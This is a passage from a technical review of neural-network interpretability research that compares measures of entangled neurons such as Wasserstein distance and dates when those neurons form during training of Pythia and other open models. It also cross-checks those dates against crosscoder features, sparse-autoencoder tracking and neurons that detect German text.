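### How well the two measures agree

Sawmya and colleagues found that WD and MD correlate strongly in the second W_up matrix of Pythia-1.4B. Kong and colleagues tested the relationship in all 32 W_gate matrices of Llama 3.1 8B. They also checked whether WD merely measures how lopsided (skewness) or heavy-tailed (kurtosis) a distribution is.

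They took the top 1% of neurons by each measure and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 if the groups share no neurons and 1 if they are identical.

| Measures compared | Jaccard index across layers | Share of each group that is also in the other |
|---|---|---|
| WD and MD | 0.67 to 0.83 | 80% to 91% |
| WD and skewness | 0.24 to 0.53 | 39% to 69% |
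| WD and kurtosis | 0.08 to 0.28 | 15% to 44% |

WD agreed best with MD in every layer. WD also overlaps substantially with skewness, so lopsidedness accounts for some of what it detects. When Kong and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons chosen by MD, the results were qualitatively the same. WD seems to be a good substitute for MD when picking out a group of neurons in a finished model.

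But some of this agreement follows from the formulas. If the distance between two outputs were unrelated to the distance between the inputs, MD would equal the mean output distance divided by the median output distance, times a factor that is the same for every neuron in the layer. That ratio depends only on the shape of the output distribution, and for a Gaussian it is 1.18. For a neuron whose outputs cluster around 0 on 90% of tokens and around 10 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster, it is about 2.2. This neuron would have nearly twice the MD of a Gaussian one, even though it would be no more likely to separate similar inputs than dissimilar ones.

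One could estimate this effect by shuffling a neuron's outputs among the tokens and computing MD again. Any excess over a Gaussian neuron that remains after shuffling comes from the shape alone. Neither group reports such a control. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) applies a similar idea to a different score in image networks. It compares each of three component scores with the values expected from randomized data, then multiplies the results, so a neuron has to stand out on all three.

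Plots of individual input pairs give more direct evidence of entanglement. For a random neuron in Pythia-1.4B, the output differences shrink as the inputs become more similar. For a Wasserstein neuron in the same layer, Sawmya and colleagues found fairly similar inputs whose outputs differed by almost the neuron's entire range. The shape of the output distribution can't explain on its own why similar inputs produce such different outputs.

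The two scores can also change by different amounts. In one experiment, Sawmya and colleagues grouped the inputs to a layer into clusters, pruned a separate copy of the layer for each cluster, and measured both scores within the clusters. Among the top 10% of neurons by WD, nearly all scores fell, but the median fall was 42% for WD and 9% for MD. A large change in WD therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equally large change in how a neuron treats similar inputs.

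### What a high score does not show

Adding features to a neuron can lower its WD, so WD doesn't measure how many features a neuron has. Suppose a neuron adds up several independent features, each equally likely to contribute −1 or +1. With one feature its WD is 0.535, and with two it is about 0.38. With 100, the sum is close to a Gaussian and the WD is about 0.05, the same as for the random neuron in Llama-2-7B. Real features are rarer and have unequal weights, but a neuron that responds weakly to very many of them can still have an ordinary WD.

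A neuron that responds to only one feature can have a high WD. If the feature is present on 10% of tokens, and the neuron has one output on those tokens and another on the rest, its WD is 0.76. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that seem to work roughly like this, including one that is active on French text and one that responds to the word "return" only in Go code. They measured activations after GELU and did not compute WD, but such a neuron would have a high WD if its pre-activations also formed two well-separated groups.

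Many of the high-WD neurons that Kong and colleagues examined in Pythia-1.4B also make fairly coherent distinctions. They looked at the token pairs that each neuron separated most relative to the distance between their inputs. One neuron separated "and" from various other tokens, another separated numerals from other tokens, and a third picked out determiners such as "the". These pairs may not show everything a neuron does, but they make it hard to treat a high WD as a sign that a neuron mixes unrelated features.

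The score also depends on the text. A neuron that switches on only for Go code could have a WD of around 0.5 in a sample where half the tokens are Go code. On Wikipedia articles without any code, it never switches on, and its WD could be close to 0, although its weights are the same. Researchers who compare checkpoints should therefore use the same text each time. Even then, a neuron's WD can change while its own weights stay the same, because earlier layers are also learning and send it different inputs.

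### Measures that look for features

Sparse probing works better when a researcher already has a particular feature in mind. Gurnee and colleagues collected texts with and without a feature, then trained a simple classifier to detect the feature from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature. They did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models.

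They scored each classifier by precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it finds. Suppose a sample has 100 French tokens and a neuron's classifier flags 120 tokens, 90 of them French. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and recall is 90/100 = 0.9. The F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.82. High recall with low precision could mean the neuron is polysemantic, or that it represents something broader than French.

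A high F1 score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the comparison texts to affect the score. Some neurons in early layers distinguished a phrase such as "social security" almost perfectly from its separate words, but also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, as expected if the phrase is represented in superposition.

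Even without superposition, several neurons can predict a feature better than one if the feature combines simpler features. For example, a model might represent "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for living people, women and soccer. A probe with k = 3 would then do much better than a probe with k = 1.

Ait Hou and Hwa use a narrower test, which can help check whether an apparently polysemantic neuron is just responding to a word. Their Sense Selectivity Index is the difference between a neuron's average activation for two meanings of a word, divided by the standard deviation. If the averages are 3 for a financial bank and 1 for a river bank, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the index is 2.5. They call neurons with an index above 2 sense-selective, and found that these made up less than 1% of the neurons in each layer of GPT-2. Calculating the index requires sentences in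 which the word's meaning is labelled.

Neuron embeddings suit the opposite case, where a researcher has a neuron and wants to know what it responds to. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) computes an embedding by multiplying each entry of the input vector by the corresponding weight, without adding up the results. For a neuron with weights (1, 1), the inputs (4, 0) and (0, 4) both give a dot product of 4. Their embeddings are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are perpendicular because different parts of the input produced the same output. WD uses only the outputs, so it would not detect this difference.

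Foote applied the method to GPT-2 small. For each neuron, he took up to 100 examples with at least 75% of its maximum activation and grouped those with similar embeddings. The number of groups and the distances between examples are rough measures of polysemanticity. One neuron had six groups. Another had two behaviours, one almost 50 times as common as the other among the examples. Someone reading only a few examples would probably have missed the rarer one.

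The number of groups depends on how similar two examples must be to be grouped together. Two of the six groups in the first neuron concerned numbers of events, and a looser cutoff might have merged them. The method also ignores weak and negative outputs. The neurons that Kong and colleagues study have much of their unusual structure in the negative range, so the method could miss much of what makes a neuron entangled.

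A neuron's weights and bias can also give a weak sign of superposition, without running the model on any text. As in the toy models, neurons in superposition should have large input weights and large negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector and found this pattern mainly in early layers. They concluded that the first quarter of the layers probably uses much more superposition than the rest. WD can't detect the pattern because normalization removes the bias and the overall size of the weights.

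Measures of superposition itself apply to a whole layer. Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, the number of recoverable features per dimension, but computing it requires knowing the feature directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions at a time. It then uses entropy to count "effective features", giving less weight to rare and weak ones. A layer with 1,000 interpretable features might have 50 effective ones if most are rarely active. These counts match the definition of superposition more closely than WD does, but they depend on how well the autoencoder finds the model's features. Crosscoders, which fit one set of features to several checkpoints, have the same weakness.

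## Dating entangled neurons across checkpoints

Two groups have directly measured when entangled neurons form, both using WD, which measures how far a neuron's normalized outputs are from a Gaussian. Both found that the neurons with the highest WD at the end of training already stand out early in the run. But they report different token counts for when this happens, and their results on how much the neurons' weights move seem to conflict.

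### The two studies

Sawmya and colleagues tracked Pythia-1.4B across 17 checkpoints: the untrained model, steps 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000, and every 10,000 steps after that. At each checkpoint they computed the WD of all 8,192 neurons in the second W_up matrix. They then selected the 3% of neurons with the highest WD at the last checkpoint and the 3% with the lowest (about 246 neurons each), and plotted each group's average WD over training.

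In the untrained model, all neurons had roughly Gaussian outputs, as expected from random weights. By step 5,000 the top group had very high scores, and its average then levelled off. Sawmya and colleagues think this is related to other reports that basic properties of training settle quickly, such as the rank of the gradient (roughly, the number of independent directions in an update). They left closer study of this period to future work.

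Kong and colleagues made the same kind of measurement in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, again in the second MLP block. They followed the top 1% of neurons by final WD, about 20 neurons in the smallest model and 205 in the largest. In most models, the WD of these neurons rose sharply within 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens.

They also tracked which inputs the most entangled neurons separate. They took the top 5% of neurons by MD in Pythia-1.4B, sampled 1,000 pairs of inputs for each, and kept the 100 pairs whose outputs differed most relative to their inputs. Early in training, nearly all of these pairs had one positive and one negative output, but pairs with two different negative outputs soon became common. This is a second sign of early change, based on pairs of inputs rather than the shape of a distribution. The evidence is weaker because the same shift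 could occur even if a neuron separates inputs exactly as before. If its average output drops below zero, more of its pairs will have two negative outputs.

Larger models tended to have a higher maximum WD. An earlier workshop paper, *Input differentiation via negative computation* (Kong, Ning and Shavit, 2025), also reported that Wasserstein neurons are more common and learn faster in larger models. Part of the difference in maximum WD may come from the number of neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons in the largest model and 2,048 in the smallest, and the maximum of ten times as many scores will usually be higher even if the scores have the same distribution. The second block is also a third of the way through a 6-layer model but only an eighteenth of the way through a 36-layer one, so its function may differ between them.

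### Ten billion or fifty billion tokens

Sawmya and colleagues write that Wasserstein neurons arise within 10 to 20 billion tokens, or steps 5,000 to 10,000. Kong and colleagues give a figure of 50 billion tokens, or about step 25,000. These numbers don't contradict each other, because neither marks when the neurons begin to change.

The study of Pythia-1.4B measured the model at step 0 and next at step 5,000, skipping the 14 checkpoints saved between them. The separation therefore happened at some point in the first 10.5 billion tokens, but it could have started as early as step 200 or as late as step 4,000, for example.

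The 50 billion figure is the point by which the group is clearly distinct in most of the models, which vary widely in size. A made-up curve shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose a group's average WD has completed 63% of its total rise by step 5,000, and every further 5,000 steps closes 63% of the remaining gap.

| What counts as the date | Training step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
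| 10% of the rise | 530 | 1.1 billion |
| Half of the rise | 3,470 | 7.3 billion |
| 95% of the rise | 15,000 | 31 billion |
| 99% of the rise | 23,000 | 48 billion |

The same neurons could thus be said to have emerged after 1 billion tokens or after 48 billion. Someone who wants to intervene before the structure forms most needs to know when the rise starts, which nobody has measured.

Other changes in Pythia models suggest which checkpoints to examine. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small Pythia models with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). They trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal states. The classifiers began to improve around step 1,000, and most of their scores were stable by about step 10,000. The information the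 classifiers relied on shifted fastest around step 2,000. If entangled neurons follow a similar schedule, their WD starts to rise within the interval that Sawmya and colleagues skipped.

This interval also includes the whole warm-up, when the learning rate climbs from near zero to its maximum. Biderman and colleagues set the warm-up to 1% of the run, or 1,430 steps. If the rate rises linearly, it has reached only 36% of its maximum at step 512, and all the updates so far add up to about 92 steps at the full rate. A flat WD curve up to step 512 might therefore reflect small updates more than a need for more text. With a shorter warm-up, the neurons could appear after fewer tokens in the same model.

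### How much the weights move

One might expect the neurons that become most unusual to be the ones whose weights change most. Sawmya and colleagues tested this by measuring each neuron's distance from its starting weights,

‖w_t − w₀‖ / ‖w₀‖

where w_t is the neuron's weight vector at step t. Neurons with high final WD had moved no further than average neurons or neurons with low WD.

Kong and colleagues used a different measure, the change in direction between checkpoints 10,000 steps apart:

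1 − cos(w_t, w_{t+10,000})

Kong and colleagues divided the amount each Wasserstein neuron changed between checkpoints by the average for its layer. These neurons changed more than average early in training and much less than average later, which they describe as rapid specialization followed by consolidation.

This is partly because one measure uses the total displacement and the other uses the displacement in each interval. Suppose two neurons keep the same length and both turn by 60 degrees over five intervals. The first turns by 40 degrees in the first interval and by 5 in each of the others, while the second turns by 12 degrees in every interval. Both finish equally far from where they started, but on the per-interval measure the first neuron scores 0.23 and the second 0.02 in the first interval, then 0.004 and 0.02 in each later interval.

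But this can't be the whole explanation. Sawmya and colleagues computed the distance from the start at every checkpoint. After the first interval, the fast starter in this example is more than three times as far from its starting point as its neighbour, so their plot should show such a gap early on.

The other difference is that distance depends on a vector's length as well as its direction, while the cosine depends only on direction:

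| Change, starting from (1, 0) | New weights | Distance from start | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns by 60 degrees, same length | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doubles in length, same direction | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Wasserstein neurons may turn more than other neurons early on but grow less, so that both move about the same distance. This would fit with what Sawmya and colleagues found, that neurons with high WD have, if anything, slightly smaller weights than average. Growth can also make differences in direction matter less to the distance. A vector that triples in length ends up 2.6 starting lengths away if it turns by 60 degrees and 3.2 if it turns by 90, so turning 50% more adds only about a fifth to the distance. Neither paper reports both measures for the same group of neurons, so this reconciliation is plausible but untested.

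Together, the two results suggest tracking the direction of the weights, rather than how far they have moved, to find future Wasserstein neurons in a partly trained model. Checkpoints 10,000 steps apart are too widely spaced to show how early this would work, because the whole separation seen in Pythia-1.4B happens within the first interval.

### Changes in the weight distribution

The distribution of weights across the whole network also changes early in training. In *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture plotted histograms of the weights in Pythia models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The weights start out Gaussian, and most of them later look closer to a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has more extreme values.

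When this change happens depends on the matrix. In the attention matrices that compute queries, keys and values, it comes rather suddenly at about step 20,000. In the MLP matrices, it happens within the first few thousand steps and seems to be finished by step 20,000. The attention output matrix stays mostly Gaussian throughout. Entangled neurons are visible by step 5,000, so the early shift in the MLP weights fits them better than the attention shift, which comes too late to explain them and occurs in a different part of the network.

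Even there, the match in timing is weak evidence of a connection. A histogram pools all the weights in a matrix, whereas WD concerns the outputs of a single neuron, which can stay close to Gaussian even if the weights are heavy-tailed.

Conjecture also found that the overall size of the MLP weights and their distance from initialization rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then fell or levelled off. Several other quantities changed direction in the same period. Conjecture suggested that the learning-rate warm-up might end around step 20,000, but Biderman and colleagues' published settings end it at step 1,430, so the cause must be something else. Conjecture used an early release of Pythia that EleutherAI later replaced. Three of the model sizes in that release were trained with batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million, so its step numbers may not match the current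 suite's exactly.

Such findings don't always carry over to other models. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, researchers at Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, report that the weights in OLMo 7B 0724 shrink steadily throughout pretraining, without the initial growth seen in Pythia. They also compared it with T5, another older model, and listed weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer and model size as possible reasons for the difference.

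### What choosing neurons by their final score leaves out

Both studies choose their neurons at the end of training and trace them backwards. If early and final scores were unrelated, the final top group would look like an average group at step 5,000. The group already differs from average at that step, so the early separation isn't an artefact of this selection.

A neuron with a high WD at step 5,000 but an ordinary one at step 143,000 would count towards the layer's average but wouldn't appear in the curve for Wasserstein neurons. Such neurons plausibly exist, since some Pythia neurons learn to detect a context early in training and later stop doing so. The published curves show that neurons that end up entangled tend to become so early. Someone planning an early intervention would also need to know whether neurons that become entangled early tend to stay that way, which the curves don't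 show.

Suppose that 500 neurons have a WD above 0.3 at step 5,000, 246 do at the end of training, and 200 are in both groups. Then 81% of the final group was entangled early, but only 40% of the early group stayed entangled. If a researcher protected or modified all 500 neurons at step 5,000, 300 of them would be neurons that were going to drop out of the entangled group anyway.

Percentiles would partly hide this, because the top 3% at step 5,000 and the top 3% at the end each have 246 neurons, so any overlap is the same share of both groups. If 150 neurons were in both, 61% of the final group would have been there early, and the same share of the early group would have remained. The overlap would still be worth knowing (chance alone would give about seven neurons), but neither paper reports it.

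The group averages also don't show how individual neurons change. An average WD of 0.325 could mean that every neuron scores 0.325, or that half score 0.6 and half 0.05. The error bars show one standard error of the mean, which for 246 neurons is about a sixteenth of the standard deviation, so they can be narrow even when the neurons differ a lot. Individual curves would show whether neurons become entangled one at a time in sudden jumps, as the toy models of superposition suggest, or whether their scores rise gradually together.

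### One layer, one model family, one text

Sawmya and colleagues found neurons with high WD in every MLP block of finished models, but both dating studies tracked only the second block. That block may not be typical, because its MLP is the first to receive information from other tokens. In each Pythia block, attention and the MLP take the same input, so the first MLP receives only the embedding of the current token (the vector that the model looks up for it).

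The embeddings also seem to settle early. Conjecture found that their correlation structure formed very quickly and then stayed broadly stable. The second block's inputs may therefore settle sooner than those of block 20, which depend on all the earlier blocks. That alone could cause the second block's neurons to become entangled earlier. The second layer also stands out in how it separates inputs. In the finished Pythia-1.4B, Kong and colleagues found that pairs with two negative outputs were more common there than in any other layer.

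The measurements also come from a single text collection, WikiText-2. Neurons that separate inputs mainly in code or other languages could form earlier or later without affecting the result. Each of the larger Pythia models in the study comes from one training run, so the data can't show how much the date would vary if EleutherAI trained the same model again.

### A better way to date them

Researchers could fix most of these problems with existing checkpoints. Computing WD at all 16 Pythia checkpoints from step 0 to step 5,000, and then at wider intervals, would replace the upper limit with a curve. The gap between steps 512 and 1,000, in the middle of the warm-up, would remain.

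The next step is to choose groups at several early checkpoints, for example steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000, and follow each group to the end of training. Using both a percentile and a fixed WD cutoff would show which neurons are entangled at each checkpoint and how many there are. The group chosen at the end is still useful for comparison. Another useful check would be whether the ranking at step 0 predicts the final ranking better than chance, the same test that the collision model suggests for polysemantic neurons.

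The same text should be used at every checkpoint, with separate samples of encyclopedia articles, code and other material. One could estimate how much of a change in WD comes from a neuron's weights, and how much from its inputs, by combining the weights from one checkpoint with the inputs from another. This test would only be informative for checkpoints fairly close together, because earlier layers may come to represent the same information along different directions.

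Outlier tokens need a separate check, because a few extreme outputs can produce a high WD on their own. For example, suppose a neuron's outputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, except that one token in 1,000 gives an output of 100. These rare tokens raise the standard deviation to about 3.3. Normalization then squeezes the ordinary outputs into a narrow peak, and the WD is about 0.58. That is higher than the 0.524 of the entangled neuron from Llama-2-7B, even though this neuron's outputs are Gaussian on 99.9% of tokens.

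Conjecture found that extreme values in Pythia's residual stream grow rapidly early in training, just when WD rises. Such outliers would strongly raise kurtosis, but in a finished Llama model the neurons with the highest WD overlap little with those with the highest kurtosis, so outliers are probably not the main source of high WD there. No one has published this comparison for early Pythia checkpoints. Outliers may have little effect on the existing results, because Conjecture saw only small extreme values in the first few blocks. They are more likely to distort measurements in the middle layers, where they are largest. Computing WD with and without the most extreme tokens would show whether outliers inflate it.

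The runs that van der Wal and colleagues released are the obvious resource for studying variation between runs. Together with the original models, they provide ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. None of these models is as large as Pythia-1.4B, so researchers could not use them to repeat the study of that model.

Their own results suggest that dates are often, but not always, stable across seeds. They grouped checkpoints into stages using statistics of the weights. In the 14-million-parameter model, the second stage began at step 5,000 on average, with a spread of about 700 steps between seeds. In the 410-million-parameter model, it began at step 18,000 with a spread of more than 22,000, even after they left out two runs with sudden loss spikes.

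Each of these seeds changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so a difference between runs could come from either. Neuron 100 in one run also has no particular relation to neuron 100 in another, because one can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes. Comparing seeds can therefore show whether the number of entangled neurons and the time they form vary, but it can't show directly whether the same neurons become entangled.

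### Checkpoints from other models

No published study seems to have dated Wasserstein neurons in OLMo or any other open model family, though suitable checkpoints are available. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, for example, uses an early-training release of OLMo-2 1B.

The paper (2026) uses 37 of its checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. This range covers both dates proposed for Pythia, which was trained on about the same number of tokens per step. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from OLMo 3, a larger and newer model, including steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000.

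The same step number can mean different amounts of training data in different model families. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) repeats a Pythia analysis of attention on 44 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. It compares the models by tokens because each OLMo-2-7B step covers 4.2 million tokens, twice as many as a Pythia step. Pythia's step 5,000 therefore corresponds to about step 2,500 in OLMo-2-7B. In that analysis, the two families behaved very similarly at the start of training, so at least some findings about early training in Pythia generalize.

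A replication would also have to choose its neurons and layers carefully. OLMo models use Llama's three-matrix MLP block, so the neurons to track are the rows of W_gate. Their MLP blocks run after attention, not in parallel with it as in Pythia, so even the first one receives information from other tokens. OLMo's first MLP block may therefore be the closest match to Pythia's second.

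## Cross-checking the date with features and context neurons

WD shows when a neuron's outputs become unusual, but it does not measure features. Other groups have dated changes in the same Pythia models by tracking features, neurons that detect German text, and the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into predictions. Several of their dates fall near step 1,000, inside the interval that the WD study of Pythia-1.4B skipped. Others are much later, mostly because the methods date different events.

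### Following one feature through training

Training a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint makes features hard to match across checkpoints, because feature 17 in one dictionary (the set of directions an autoencoder learns) has no particular relation to feature 17 in the next. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B this way. They ran the same text through every checkpoint and recorded aₜ(x), the activity of one middle layer for token x at checkpoint t. The crosscoder then computes

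f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ

The encoder matrices Eₜ combine the activity from all checkpoints into one shared code f(x), with one number per feature. The function σ sets small values to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. Each checkpoint has its own decoder Dₜ, which turns the shared code into an estimate of that checkpoint's activity. Column i of Dₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and its length, the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

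Suppose a feature responds to French and has a code of 3 on some French token. If the model has no such feature at step 512, a long decoder vector for that checkpoint would add something to the estimate that isn't in the activity, which would increase the reconstruction error. The training loss also includes a penalty that grows with the code times the decoder norm. The error and the penalty both push the norm towards zero. With a norm of 0.02 at step 512 and 1.2 at the last checkpoint, the feature contributes vectors of length 0.06 and 3.6.

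Ge and colleagues tested whether the decoder norm measures a feature's strength. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict from the model's activity whether a given feature was active on a token. Higher norms went with lower probe error, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norm is therefore a good indicator of how clearly a checkpoint separates a feature's tokens from the rest.

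They used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and trained on 800 million tokens. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, or 128 for each of the layer's 768 dimensions. The largest for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768, or 8 per dimension.

### Most features start near step 1,000

Most of the features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained model, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a feature first visible at step 1,000 could have appeared soon after step 512. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features existed from the start, probably because those layers mainly represent single tokens, which even random weights can tell apart.

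Some features grew suddenly and others gradually, so the jumps seen in toy models are only part of what happens. Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are concentrated early in training, a feature present from step 1,000 to the end appears in only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%). A lifetime above 60% therefore means that a feature stayed for almost all of the remaining run.

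The features' directions changed at about the same time. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards, and it then rotated more slowly. This evidence is only partly independent, because Ge and colleagues report it for the newly formed features. Those features had little strength before step 1,000, so their early directions may be mostly noise, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

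More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 100 of the new features for complexity, from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between complexity and the time of the peak was 0.309, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002) but accounts for only about 10% of the variation. The order is clearer for specific types of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, and features for broad contexts mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

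Features can also replace each other while the model performs the same task. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to choose a plural verb although the nearest noun is singular. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to this choice. Three features that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, were each the largest contributor at different points in training.

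### Two phases of learning, and what they show about superposition

If few features form before step 1,000, something else must explain why the loss falls so fast by then. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with how often each token occurs and how often it follows the token before it. Early in training, the predictions came close to both statistics, and the loss approached the level that a model using only these statistics would reach. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase.

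They also tried to measure superposition directly. At each checkpoint, they applied Elhage and colleagues' score for the share of a dimension each feature has to the decoder vectors, then added up the scores of all features. As a share of the layer's dimensions, the total fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% in Pythia-160M. It ended lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because that crosscoder was too small. They interpret this to mean that the initial features form a weak superposition, which the model then compresses to make room for new features.

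This total can't show whether a layer is in superposition. It can never exceed the number of dimensions, however many features there are, and it reaches that maximum both when features are perpendicular and when they overlap evenly. In two dimensions:

| Directions (all of length 1) | Features | Total of the scores | Share of the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 120 degrees apart | 3 | 2 | 100% |
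| 49 degrees apart | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| At 0, 30 and 60 degrees | 3 | 1.4 | 70% |

The arrangements with three features have the same totals as those with two, even though only those with three have more features than dimensions. A fall in the total does show that the directions have become less evenly spread. The change near step 1,000 is therefore evidence that the features were rearranged, but it doesn't show when they began to outnumber the dimensions.

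The dictionary size doesn't settle this either, because Ge and colleagues chose it, and a crosscoder finds features even in an untrained model. Counting the features with a substantial decoder norm at each checkpoint would show when the count passes 768, but the result would probably depend on the dictionary size, because crosscoders sometimes split one feature into several similar ones.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also gives evidence for distinct phases, without relying on a dictionary. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a model's activity spreads. In Pythia and OLMo models, it went through three phases during pretraining rather than changing steadily in one direction. Effective rank can't exceed the number of dimensions, so it can't date superposition either.

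### Dictionaries fitted in other ways

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called SAE-Track, which trains a series of sparse autoencoders, starting each one from the weights of the one before. This keeps the feature numbering roughly aligned across the series, and every autoencoder after the first takes much less compute to train. The paper applies the method to Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and to two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford.

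They found that features for single tokens existed from the start, while features for broader concepts formed later. Their examples of the intermediate stage come from checkpoints 15 to 21 (steps 5,000 to 11,000). One feature became more specific in meaning while still responding to the same word. At first it responded to the token "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end of training its strongest examples all concerned companies.

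To measure how far a feature had formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most at the end of training. At every earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity of the model's activity on those tokens and subtracted the average for random tokens. For most concept features, this difference rose gradually.

The measure fails when all activity points in nearly the same direction. If random tokens have a similarity of 0.98, the score can't exceed 0.02, however well the feature has formed. This happened early in training in one of the GPT-2 models. Like the WD curves, the measure misses anything that formed early and later disappeared.

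In the same study, many features kept changing direction after their meaning had become stable. This is a problem for methods that search earlier checkpoints using the final model's feature directions, as Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using the model's activity at the end of exam questions on subjects such as physics and law. They then applied it to 25 checkpoints and counted how many of its concepts became active.

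Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then dropped by 32 points before rising by 56 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000. By the end, it was above 99%.

These dates mark when the model's activity began to match the finished model's directions. If a physics feature exists at step 10,000 but its direction is 80 degrees away from its final one, the autoencoder detects only about 17% of its strength. The autoencoder also allows just one active feature per question, so a small change in direction can change which feature is active. Either effect could contribute to the sudden drop and recovery. The share should be near 100% at the end because the autoencoder was trained on that checkpoint. This dictionary also can't provide evidence of superposition, because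 it has only 512 features for 5,120 dimensions.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked when features begin to matter for grammar. They tested versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters each on choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. Between steps 64 and 2,000, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%, and the activity of its middle layer changed markedly.

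They then trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce each checkpoint's preference for the correct verb. Dividing the estimate for one checkpoint by the sum over all the checkpoints compared gives the feature's relative indirect effect at that checkpoint. For example, if removing a feature lowers the preference by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000, its scores are also 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and it matters most at step 143,000. Drops of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 would give the same scores, so the scores show when a feature matters most but not how much it matters.

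Early on, many of the most important features detected particular tokens, such as the ending "-ans" in "vans". Later ones detected grammatical categories, such as plural nouns for people. New features of this kind kept emerging after step 2,000, even though accuracy had levelled off. One feature that detects prepositions scored 0.99 at the last checkpoint. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages later merged into shared ones.

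The early date in this study comes from the accuracy curve and the similarity of the activity, which Bayazit and colleagues used to choose their checkpoints. The crosscoders show what changed between those checkpoints, but a crosscoder with three checkpoints can only narrow the timing of a change to the interval between two of them.

### German neurons that come and go

Features in a dictionary depend on how it was trained. Studying a single neuron that detects a known property avoids this problem. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in Pythia-70M that distinguish German from English. For each neuron, they trained a classifier to tell the two languages apart from its activation alone.

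They found 229 neurons, about 2% of the model's total, with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. A classifier that always predicts "German" would score 0.67 on their balanced data. Most of these neurons became good detectors around checkpoint 10 and were no longer good detectors by checkpoint 15. These checkpoints correspond to steps 512 and 5,000 in Xu and colleagues' list of Pythia checkpoints.

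One neuron in layer 3 kept improving. Quirke and colleagues tested its importance by fixing its activation at its average on English text and measuring how much worse the model predicted German. Its ability to detect German developed long before the model relied on it:

| Checkpoint | Training step | Result for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3,000 | Detects German with an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Fixing it raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
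| 30 | 20,000 | Detects German with an F1 score of 0.97 |
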